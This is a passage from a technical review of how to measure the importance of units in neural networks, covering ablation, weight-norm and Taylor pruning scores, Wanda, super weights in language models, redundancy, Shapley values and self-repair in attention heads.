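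Their replacement keeps the distance but adds two things about the route back to the initial weights. Let α be the position on the straight line between the initial weights (α = 0) and the trained ones (α = 1), and let σ be the amount of random noise added to the weights at that point. A module's criticality is the smallest value of

α² × distance² / σ²

for which the network's average training error stays below a chosen limit. A module scores low if its weights can go most of the way back, and can tolerate a lot of noise there. For example, take a module that has moved a distance of 10 but can return to α = 0.1 with noise of 0.5. Its score is at most 0.01 × 100/0.25 = 4. If another module has moved only 5, but the best it can manage is α = 0.8 with noise of 0.1, its score is 0.64 × 25/0.01 = 1,600. The second module is far more critical, although it moved half as far.

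The sum of this score over all modules was better than earlier measures at ranking network designs by how well they generalize. But calculating the score requires running the network on training images repeatedly with altered weights, which a predictor based on weights alone was supposed to avoid.

All of this evidence concerns layers, and differences between layers could hide a relation among units within a single layer. The equivalent experiment on the digit network would take little compute. It would reset each unit's 784 weights to their initial values instead of zero, and compare the resulting loss with the loss from removing the unit. If the two losses were nearly the same for unit 12, its importance would come from training. If resetting raised the loss much less than removal did, much of the unit's importance would have been present before training.

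### Later work on the predictor

No one appears to have independently replicated the Mann-Whitney result. The Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation, where Meyes works, reports about 275 citations of the 2019 paper, and Meyes describes the paper as the methodological foundation of his dissertation. Later studies in the dissertation used ablation to find which parts of a network balance a pendulum or detect cracks in car body parts from sensor data.

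*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, cites the earlier finding that a unit's importance depends on how far the distribution of its incoming weights changes during training. It could have repeated the test on a larger scale but did not. The study trained three copies of a network on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. The network had three convolutional layers and two fully connected hidden layers, the latter with 512 units each. The paper maps units by what activates them, how selective they are and which classes the network recognises less well without them.

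These maps did not match, and the researchers concluded that no single measure sufficiently describes a unit's role. They also warned that ablating one unit cannot show whether it is important in itself or only as part of an important path. The networks tolerated damage so well that the researchers removed half the units of a layer at a time for their main results. Such spare capacity would make it harder to find a unit like number 12 and to say what its weights should look like.

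Gutknecht and colleagues came closer to a successful predictor, using digit-classification networks even smaller than the 2019 network. They examined three hidden layers of five units each in ten trained networks. For each unit, they calculated its vulnerability, which is the share of the layer's information about the class lost when ignoring that unit. If two units carry the same information, both have a vulnerability of zero. The Spearman correlation between a unit's vulnerability and the accuracy lost by removing it was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 in the three layers.

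None of the five measures they compared with vulnerability did as well in all three layers. One of these, the size of the incoming weights, correlated positively with the damage in two layers and negatively in the third. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, likewise found that the link between weight size and importance in digit networks varies with the number of units and the training method. Neither comparison included the change in weights since initialization. Computing vulnerability also requires the activations of all the units in a layer on many labelled images, so its success is not evidence for a predictor that uses only weights.

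## Weight size as a predictor of importance

Anyone with a trained network can measure the size of a unit's weights, but measuring how far they have moved also requires the initial weights. Engineers who prune networks often assume that units with small weights are unimportant because small incoming weights produce weak activations, which have little effect on later layers. Zhou and colleagues found that units with a larger L1 norm tended to matter more, both overall and to single classes, which also suggests that weight size is informative.

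### Pruning by the L1 norm

*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* turned the assumption into a simple procedure:

1. For each filter in a layer, add up the absolute values of its weights.
2. Sort the layer's filters by this sum, which is the L1 norm.
3. Remove the filters with the smallest sums, along with their feature maps and the next layer's weights for those maps.
4. Copy the remaining weights into a smaller network and retrain it.

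Ranking the filters requires no images, but the researchers used images to decide how many to remove from each layer. They retrained for a quarter of the original training time.

| Network | Computation saved | Error before pruning | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | 34.2% | 6.75% | 6.60% |
| ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 6.47% | 6.70% |
| ResNet-34 on ImageNet | 24.2% | 26.77% | 27.83% |

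These are the lowest errors at any point during retraining, so they make the results look slightly better than they are. They are also little evidence about the ranking, because the smaller VGG-16 had an error of 6.88 per cent when the researchers trained it from new random weights. Keeping the trained filters therefore lowered the error by only 0.28 points.

A comparison of filter rankings on VGG-16 is better evidence. In most layers, removing the smallest filters left the network more accurate than removing random ones, and this was true in all layers when 90 per cent of the filters were removed. Removing the largest filters did the most harm. The norm was therefore related to importance in this network. The usual reasoning cannot explain why, because the network applied batch normalization after every convolutional layer, which cancels the effect of weight size on activations.

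### Changing the norm without changing the network

Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can leave the network's function unchanged. For example, a unit with incoming weights (3, −1) and bias 0.5 has an activation of 1.5 on the input (1, 2). If its outgoing weights are (1.5, −0.5), it contributes (2.25, −0.75) to the class scores. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten changes the activation to 15 and the outgoing weights to (0.15, −0.05), but the contribution is still (2.25, −0.75).

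This works for every input because multiplying a ReLU's input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Ablating the unit has the same effect before and after the change, but the unit's L1 norm has risen from 4 to 40. With a different factor for each unit, one could put a layer's units in any order of incoming norm without changing any predictions. The norm therefore cannot define importance, and at most it can correlate with importance in the networks that training produces.

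The size of a unit's incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weights is one weight-only score that stays the same under this change, because one factor rises tenfold and the other falls tenfold.

With batch normalization, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten does not change its output, so the outgoing weights do not need to change. The standard deviation of the weighted sum also becomes ten times as large, and normalization divides by it, which cancels the change. The learned scale and shift applied afterwards determine the size of the activation. Some pruning methods rank units by the learned scale instead of by weight size, which makes more sense in these networks.

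Extremely small weights are an exception. Implementations add a small constant, commonly 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If a unit's weighted sum has a standard deviation of one millionth, the normalized value has a standard deviation of about 0.0003 instead of 1, so the unit outputs almost the same value for every image.

### How training makes the norm informative

The scale of a trained unit's weights is not arbitrary, because the units in a layer usually start with similar norms and weight decay then favours some scales over others. Let p be the norm of a ReLU unit's incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and q the norm of its outgoing weights. Weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which for this unit is p² + q². Rescaling the unit changes p and q but not their product, and for a given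 product p² + q² is smallest when p = q. For example, it is 100.01 when p = 10 and q = 0.1, but 2 when p = q = 1.

Weight decay therefore pulls the lengths of a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors together. Once they are equal, each is the square root of their product, so ranking units by incoming length gives the same order as ranking them by that product, which rescaling cannot change. Weight decay also shrinks the weights of units that do not help lower the loss, because no gradient pushes them back up. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, likewise expect such penalties to make unimportant filters smaller.

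The argument about balance fails with batch normalization, but another may explain the results on VGG-16. If a filter's length has no effect on the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to the filter. By Pythagoras's theorem, a perpendicular step of length s adds s² to the filter's squared length. In plain gradient descent, each gradient step therefore lengthens the filter, while weight decay shortens it. Filters with large gradients end up long, and those with almost no gradient shrink towards zero. The norm then roughly reflects how much training the filter received recently, which is close to what the Mann-Whitney predictor is meant to measure.

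### How well the norm predicts damage

Molchanov and colleagues compared several scores with the effect of ablation. They removed feature maps one at a time, recorded the absolute change in loss, and calculated its Spearman correlation with each score within each layer. Four of their networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on small collections of bird or flower photographs. The table gives averages over layers, and the next part of this section explains the Taylor score.

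| Network and images | Weight size | Mean activation | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Weight size was a weak predictor in the first four networks but matched the Taylor score in the last, probably because the weights of the first four were still mostly shaped by ImageNet. A filter that is useful for telling lorries from buses may keep its large weights in a network now used only on birds. Unlike weight size, scores that use activations on bird photographs can reflect that the filter has become useless. Even on ImageNet, a correlation of 0.57 leaves many units far from their correct rank.

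*Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2018) argues that pruning by norm works only if two conditions hold. The norms in a layer must differ widely, so that there is a clear cutoff, and the smallest must be close to zero, so that those filters contribute almost nothing. Neither condition held in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet, where most norms were between 0.8 and 1.0 and the smallest was about 0.8. The first condition fits an observation in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* that layers whose filters have similar norms are more sensitive to pruning. The second is less convincing for ResNets because their batch normalization rescales each filter's output, so a filter with a norm of 0.8 could have any effect from none to a very large one.

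He and colleagues propose removing the most replaceable filters instead of the smallest. They treat each filter as a point and look for those nearest the layer's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters. In practice, they pick the filters with the smallest total distance to the others. Their choice still depends on weight size. If all the filters in a layer are perpendicular, the distance between two filters of lengths a and b is √(a² + b²), so the shortest filter has the smallest total distance. Both methods then choose the same filters. They differ only where some filters point in similar directions.

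A VGG network had an accuracy of 93.58 per cent on CIFAR-10. Removing filters by norm lowered this to 77.45 per cent, and removing them by the geometric median lowered it to 80.38 per cent. After 40 passes through the training images, the two networks reached 93.22 and 93.24 per cent, respectively. The difference between the methods fell from 2.93 points to 0.02, but rose to 0.72 after 160 passes.

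### Damage that retraining can repair

The VGG network lost 16.13 points when it was pruned by norm, and 40 passes of retraining restored all but 0.36 of them. Ablation measures only the initial loss, while pruning researchers mostly report the loss that remains after retraining, because they want a good small network. When retraining can recover so much of the loss, a small network that performs well is weak evidence that the ranking identified unimportant units.

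Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, tested this by removing filters at random. They pruned VGG-16 one layer at a time, from the last to the first, and retrained it briefly after each layer and for longer at the end. Its accuracy on ImageNet before pruning was 69 per cent. With half the filters removed, the network pruned by L1 norm reached 59.3 per cent and the randomly pruned one 56.9 per cent. When the final retraining used all the training images instead of a tenth of them, the results were 67.6 and 67.0 per cent. In ResNet-50, random pruning was slightly ahead at every level they tested. When they removed half the filters from 16 layers, for example, it reached 68.3 per cent against 67.7.

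The L1 norm was still the best of the six rankings on VGG-16 and the only one that beat random removal at all three pruning levels. Ranking by the size of the gradient with respect to the filter's weights did worst.

Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy immediately after pruning each layer, before retraining. Random removal did no more damage than the rankings, except in the first four layers, where pruning by L1 norm was less harmful. In the comparison on CIFAR-10, however, removing the smallest filters beat random removal in most layers. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so VGG-16 may have had many nearly idle filters there, which a ranking by norm can find easily. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and may leave fewer filters idle.

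### Activation times gradient

The Taylor score estimates the effect of ablating a unit without performing the ablation. Let h be the unit's activation on one image and g the derivative of the loss with respect to h. If the loss were linear in h, setting h to zero would change the loss by −hg. Molchanov and colleagues average the absolute value of this product over many images. For a feature map, they average the product over positions before taking the absolute value. One forward and one backward pass per image give the scores of all units, whereas ablating each feature map in VGG-16 takes 4,224 separate tests.

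Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes h ten times as large and g a tenth as large, so the Taylor score stays the same. The score also depends on whether the unit's contribution matters for the decision. The following table shows the scores for three of the earlier examples, each with an activation of 2 and class A as the right answer.

| Scores for A and B | Outgoing weights | Taylor estimate of the rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
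|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.08 | 2.74 |
| (4, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (9, 3) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The estimate is exact for the unit that supports both classes equally. It is too low for the other two because the loss curves upwards as the network's confidence in A falls. The error is proportionally largest in the last row, where the network's initial confidence is very high and a small change in activation hardly affects the loss. Molchanov and colleagues knowingly ignore this curvature. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from around 1990, uses the curvature and ignores the slope, on the grounds that the average slope is close to zero in a fully trained network. Molchanov and colleagues avoid this problem by taking absolute values before averaging over images, so that positive and negative slopes do not cancel.

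The Taylor score's advantage was smaller when the network was retrained between removals. In AlexNet on ImageNet, the score then beat random removal by 1 to 10 percentage points for the same number of feature maps, and by 0 to 4 points for the same amount of computation.

### Activation times outgoing weights

A simpler score follows from the earlier formula, in which removing a unit from the last hidden layer changes the class scores by −a times v, where a is the unit's activation and v is its vector of outgoing weights. The length of this change is the size of a times the length of v, so a score based only on weights or only on activations leaves out one of the two factors. For many inputs, the score can be the root-mean-square activation (the square root of the average of a²) times the length of v, which is exactly the root-mean-square change in the class scores.

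The incoming weights affect this score only through a, and their size is a poor predictor of a. A unit with large incoming weights may rarely activate because its bias is strongly negative or because its inputs usually cancel out.

However, a larger change does not always do more damage. In the example above, the unit with outgoing weights (1.5, 1.5) gets a product of 4.24 and the one with (1.5, −0.5) gets 3.16, yet only the second affects the decision. Subtracting the average outgoing weight from each entry of v would fix this in the last layer, where only differences between class scores matter. In earlier layers, the product measures how much the next layer's weighted sums change, but whether that change helps or harms classification depends on the rest of the network. The Taylor score accounts for the rest of the network through the gradient.

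*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) popularized scoring a weight by its absolute value times the size of its input. The method, called Wanda (for "weights and activations"), scores single weights rather than units. Suppose a unit has weights 0.1 and 1 on inputs of typical size 100 and 2. The smaller weight contributes 10 and the larger only 2, so Wanda would remove the larger one first. Inputs often differ this much in language models, where a few activations can be about 100 times as large as the rest.

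Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B without retraining and measured its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 when they removed the smallest weights in each layer, but only to 7.26 when they used Wanda to choose the weights. They estimated the activations for Wanda from 128 passages of text, and with only one passage the perplexity was still 7.66.

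This improvement came partly from the activations and partly from how Wanda groups weights for comparison. Wanda removes half the weights that lead into each unit, while the usual method removes the smallest half of a whole layer. When Sun and colleagues removed the smallest half of the weights attached to each input, using no data, perplexity was 8.86. This rule achieves 84 per cent of Wanda's improvement over the usual method. It works because it never compares weights on large inputs with weights on small ones. However, it cannot rank units, because every input keeps half its outgoing weights.

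### Scores for neurons in language models

Recent methods for removing whole neurons from language models differ in which factors they include. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) combines the absolute incoming weights with the mean size of the activation, then removes the lowest-scoring 30 per cent of neurons in each layer. *GLASS* (2025) considers activation size and a Taylor-type score as alternatives. *HydraLLM* (2026) describes activation size as simple and requiring little compute, but notes that it ignores how strongly later weights use a unit's output. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), an experiment in which an AI agent pruned and edited a small language model with 250,880 neurons, adapts Wanda to whole neurons by multiplying the root-mean-square activation by the length of the outgoing weight vector. It uses this score as a baseline alongside Taylor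 scores and random selection.

Rescaling is a quick way to check such scores. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the unit's importance. The table shows how this rescaling affects its score.

| Score | Needs data | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Size of incoming weights | No | Ten times as large |
| Size of outgoing weights | No | A tenth as large |
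| Incoming size × outgoing size | No | None |
| Activation size | Yes | Ten times as large |
| Activation size × outgoing size | Yes | None |
| Activation × gradient | Yes | None |

Many current language models use gated neurons instead of ReLU. A gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and its activation is the product of two numbers, one computed from each set. Multiplying the "up" weights by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten leaves the model unchanged. It does change the score in *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*, because both parts of the score grow with the "up" weights and neither includes the outgoing weights. The score may still work well in models where training keeps the scales similar.

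Weight-only scores are still used, mainly as baselines, as in *NEAT*. *Layer as Puzzle Pieces* (2025) applies both the small-norm rule and a Taylor score to whole layers.

### Super weights

In a few cases, removing a single weight ruins a language model. Yu and colleagues found such weights and called them super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the effect in five models by setting one to six weights to zero. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B made its perplexity too large to compute and lowered its accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80.3 to 25.6 per cent, about the level of guessing. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000.

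Yu and colleagues located these super weights by running text through the model and looking for extreme spikes in activation. When Subramanian and colleagues instead removed the two largest weights from five other models, perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. In one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest weights were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Size alone is therefore not enough to identify a super weight.

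Subramanian and colleagues' experiment does not support their further conclusion that some language models lack super weights. They chose weights by activation spikes in one group of models and by size in the other, so they may have missed super weights in the second group. Searching those models for spikes would settle the question and would not take much data, since in OLMo-1B the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages they tried.

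Super weights are usually among the outgoing weights of MLP neurons, where a large activation can multiply them. Ablating such a neuron would also remove the super weight's contribution, so a few neurons in these models are probably far more important than any unit in the large image classifiers. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar collapse after disabling three of more than 1.1 billion "neurons" in a model with 72 billion parameters. But that is only about 65 parameters per neuron, while an MLP neuron in a model of that size has thousands of weights. The count must therefore cover something smaller or more numerous than MLP neurons, so the three critical neurons may not be single units in the usual sense.

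## Redundancy, and why removing one unit can mislead

Removing almost any single unit from a large network changes its accuracy little. The unit may do nothing useful, or it may be redundant because other units carry the same information. Ablating units one at a time cannot distinguish between these two cases.

### Two copies of one unit

Suppose a network scores the correct class 3 points above the only other class. Two identical units each add 2 points to this lead, and the rest of the network subtracts 1.

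| Units removed | Lead of the right class | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Right | 0.05 |
| Either copy | 1 | Right | 0.31 |
| Both copies | −1 | Wrong | 1.31 |

Removing either copy alone does not change accuracy, so each has zero importance by that measure, even though the classification depends on the pair. Loss is a more sensitive measure, because removing one copy raises it by 0.26. Removing both raises it by 1.26, more than twice the sum of the two separate increases.

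When one of two copies of a unit is removed, the prediction depends on the remaining copy, although that copy's weights have not changed. Comparing filters, as He and colleagues do, can find copies with similar weights. But two units can be redundant without having similar weights, for example if one responds to a zebra's stripes and the other to its mane.

Removing one of two redundant units can also leave the loss unchanged. Suppose two copies both have an activation of 1, and a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the copies' activations. The network then subtracts this unit's activation from a + b. With both copies present, the unit outputs 1 and the result is 2 − 1 = 1. If one copy is removed, the unit outputs 0 and the result is 1 − 0 = 1, so nothing after this point changes. If both are removed, the result is 0.

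Meyes and colleagues looked for such effects by removing pairs of units from their digit network. However, a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion groups of three, far too many to test them all.

### The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues found is a well-known case of redundancy. Their network predicts the text of Amazon reviews, and a simple classifier trained on the activations of its neurons can detect sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained such classifiers on four sets of reviews, with and without the sentiment neuron.

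| Neurons used | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The sentiment neuron is almost enough by itself, since using it alone lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. Yet leaving it out lowers accuracy by less than 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these sets beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford reviews. Many neurons therefore carry some information about sentiment. The researchers also say that the neuron hinders the classifier on the Stanford reviews, but removing it raised accuracy by only 0.11 points on one split of the data, which is weak evidence.

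They trained a new classifier each time, so the experiment shows what a classifier can learn from the remaining neurons. An existing classifier that gives the sentiment neuron a large weight might do much worse without it until retrained. The experiment did not test this, or whether the language model itself uses the neuron to predict text.

### Training networks with less selectivity

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) gave two reasons why ablation is a poor test of whether class selectivity matters. First, units may be redundant, with several having the same important property. Second, ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. A differently trained network might have worked without them.

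Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled selectivity during training by changing the loss to

classification loss − α × μ,

where μ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α = −1, for example, a network with a mean selectivity of 0.35 has an extra loss of 0.35, so training can lower the total loss by making units less selective.

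They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Setting α to −1 reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce the selectivity of a 20-layer ResNet by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, or by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly 2 points. The 2021 version of the paper adds a ResNet50 whose accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose by more than 1 point when they reduced selectivity.

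Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested (α = 0.1) measurably reduced accuracy, and α = 5 cut it to about 25 per cent.

A network might avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in the earlier layers rather than only moving it into combinations, but the last two may still have represented classes in selective combinations.

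These results are good evidence that image classifiers do not need highly selective units. They are weaker evidence about the selective units in ordinary networks, because a network trained with the penalty may solve the task differently, as Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied early training to find out why networks learn selective units if they are unnecessary. They tracked ten copies of ResNet-50 through 90 passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass, then fell over the next few in all but the last of the network's four main blocks.

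In the earlier blocks, removing the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, but removing random units did more damage at every stage. In the last block, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, which fits with that block being close to the class scores.

Ranadive and colleagues then penalized selectivity in the earlier blocks with α = −20. Accuracy fell sharply if the penalty applied from the start of training, but hardly at all if it began after one to five passes through the data. They concluded that selective units help a network learn and remain afterwards, when it no longer needs them. If so, ablating units in a trained network would not reveal their role in learning.

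However, the harm may have come partly from disturbing early training rather than from the loss of selectivity. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four passes also made the network much worse, while a mild penalty (α = −1) from the start made little difference. The experiment shows that large changes to selectivity do the most harm at the beginning of training, but it doesn't show that the network depends on selective units at that stage.

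### Removing groups of units

Removing groups of units can show which units matter in an existing network, whereas training new networks does not. Using groups makes it harder for redundancy to hide the units' importance. Zhou and colleagues built such groups greedily for each class. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) instead grouped units by how they respond.

For each class, they measured each unit's mean activation on all images and its selectivity, defined as its mean activation on the class minus its mean activation on other classes. They divided each layer's units into four equal parts by selectivity, then divided each part into four by mean activation, giving 16 groups of equal size. They set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

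The experiments covered 50 ImageNet classes for AlexNet and eight for VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. In all four networks, removing the units that were both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. In one AlexNet layer, removing them lowered the bookcase class by nearly 300 places in the ranking. Selectivity alone predicted the damage less well because it grouped these units with others that were selective but only weakly active.

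The selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues also doesn't measure how large a unit's activations are. A unit with a mean activation of 9 on one class and 1 on the others has an index of 0.8, and so does a unit with means of 0.09 and 0.01. If their outgoing weights are equal, removing the first unit changes later layers a hundred times as much as removing the second.

Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify a class from the activations of either the units that favoured it or the units that favoured other classes. The classifiers did well with both groups. Yet removing the units that favoured other classes did not make the network worse at recognizing the class. A group of units can therefore carry information about a class even when the network can recognize that class just as well without them.

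The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In MobileNetV2, highly active groups were important even when they were less selective, and in ResNet101 several other groups also mattered. Removing the most active units also takes away the most activity, so the comparison does not show how much of the damage comes from losing the information those units carry.

Even large groups of neurons can be redundant. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), removing about 400 neurons from layer 2 of a language model, or 200 to 300 from layers 7 and 12, usually left the error rate unchanged. Errors became common only after removing 80 to 90 per cent of the neurons. Shifting the activations of relatively few neurons had a larger effect than removing them. A network can therefore be sensitive to changes in a neuron's activation even if it performs well without that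 neuron.

### Dividing the credit among units

A unit's importance depends on which other units are present, so one could average it over many combinations of the others. This is the idea behind the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this rule to the units of a neural network.

Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are working. For a network with n units, the value of unit i is

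(1/n) × the sum, over all sets S without i, of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

where |S| is the number of units in S and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that do not contain i. Equivalently, one can add the units to the network in a random order, record how much performance changes when unit i joins, and average over all possible orders.

Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only way to divide the total performance that meets three conditions. A unit that never changes performance gets zero, two units that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values, and a unit's value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values for each measure.

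In the example with two copies, let V be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and keep the rest of the network in place. Without either copy, V is 0. If copy A is added first, V rises to 1, and adding B then changes nothing. If B is added first, adding A changes nothing. A's average contribution over the two orders is therefore (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and B's is the same, whereas single ablation would give both zero.

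The value does not reveal whether two units are copies, as a comparison with two units that are both necessary shows:

| | Either unit is enough | Both units are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| V with neither unit | 0 | 0 |
| V with one unit | 1 | 0 |
| V with both units | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of performance when one is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A unit can also have a low value even though its function is important, if many other units share that function. If any one of ten copies is enough for a right answer, each has a value of only 0.1.

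Computing the values exactly requires testing every combination of units, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by removing units in random orders. They stopped each sequence once the network had lost too many units to work. The estimates therefore reflect what a unit adds to a network that still works.

They applied the method to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters, and removed filters by replacing their outputs with their mean outputs. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Even when many of a large network's filters are dispensable, its accuracy can therefore depend on a very small group for which the others cannot compensate.

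This result alone does not show that single ablation would have missed those filters, but the researchers compared the methods for four classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more than removing the same number chosen by single ablation, weight size or response size. This supports the idea that interactions between units matter, although four classes are a small sample.

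Dropout made filters more redundant. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network to classify photographs of faces, with and without dropout of whole filters. With dropout, the filters' values were closer to zero, and accuracy fell less when they removed the filters with the highest values. But removing the top 30 still ruined its accuracy.

### Compensation in language models

Removing a unit does not change the output of its copies in the same layer. In a language model, however, components in later layers may change their output when an earlier component is removed, as McGrath and colleagues found for whole layers. Their model was trained without any form of dropout, so the effect does not depend on training with missing parts.

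In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. They call the 0.3 difference self-repair. They found it for many heads in later layers, across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from word to word and was sometimes large enough to improve the prediction.

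Some self-repair happens without anything replacing the missing information. Removing a head often makes the model's running sum smaller, so the rescaling before the scores are computed amplifies what is left. Suppose the right word has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the amplification is 2 per cent. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the rescaling raises to 14.79. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect could account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

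Attention heads can also compensate internally. A head takes a weighted average of values from different positions, with weights that add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Blocking the first position moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1.

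In other cases, later components do take over. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three heads help it choose "Mary", and eight others are known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the correct name's score exceeded the other name's. Removing the three main heads reduced this lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

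Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup can be indistinguishable from a useless unit in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. For example, suppose a main unit has an activation of 1. A later backup unit has a bias of 1 and a weight of −2 from the main unit, so its weighted sum is −1 and its activation is 0. If the main unit is removed, the backup's activation rises to 1 and it can replace the main unit. While the main unit is present, a useless unit whose activation is always 0 looks the same as the backup if both have the same outgoing weights. In this example, though, the incoming weights do distinguish them.

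To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, once with the main heads present and once without them. They then rank heads by how much the effect grows. On GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The method was less precise in 12 further tests, where the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with the amount of repair the head performed.

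*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in a vision model. It compared removing a block of the network with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the content of the block as well as the size of the disturbance.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components do not switch on in response to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved these neurons' activations towards their values for the opposite kind of statement, then measured how the contributions of 81 later neurons and other small components changed.

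For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly. Fifty-two, which the researchers call counterweights, gave more support to the right answer as the main signal weakened. Many of these already reduced support for the right answer in the intact model, so weakening the main neurons also weakened that effect. The ReLU unit that cancels the surplus in the two-copy example works in much the same way.

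A component that stays inactive until the main signal is lost would be unlikely to produce a straight line. The line fits better with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups in GPT-2 already contributed before any main heads were removed, and contributed more as more of those heads were removed. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question in the four models, and chose components whose outgoing weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

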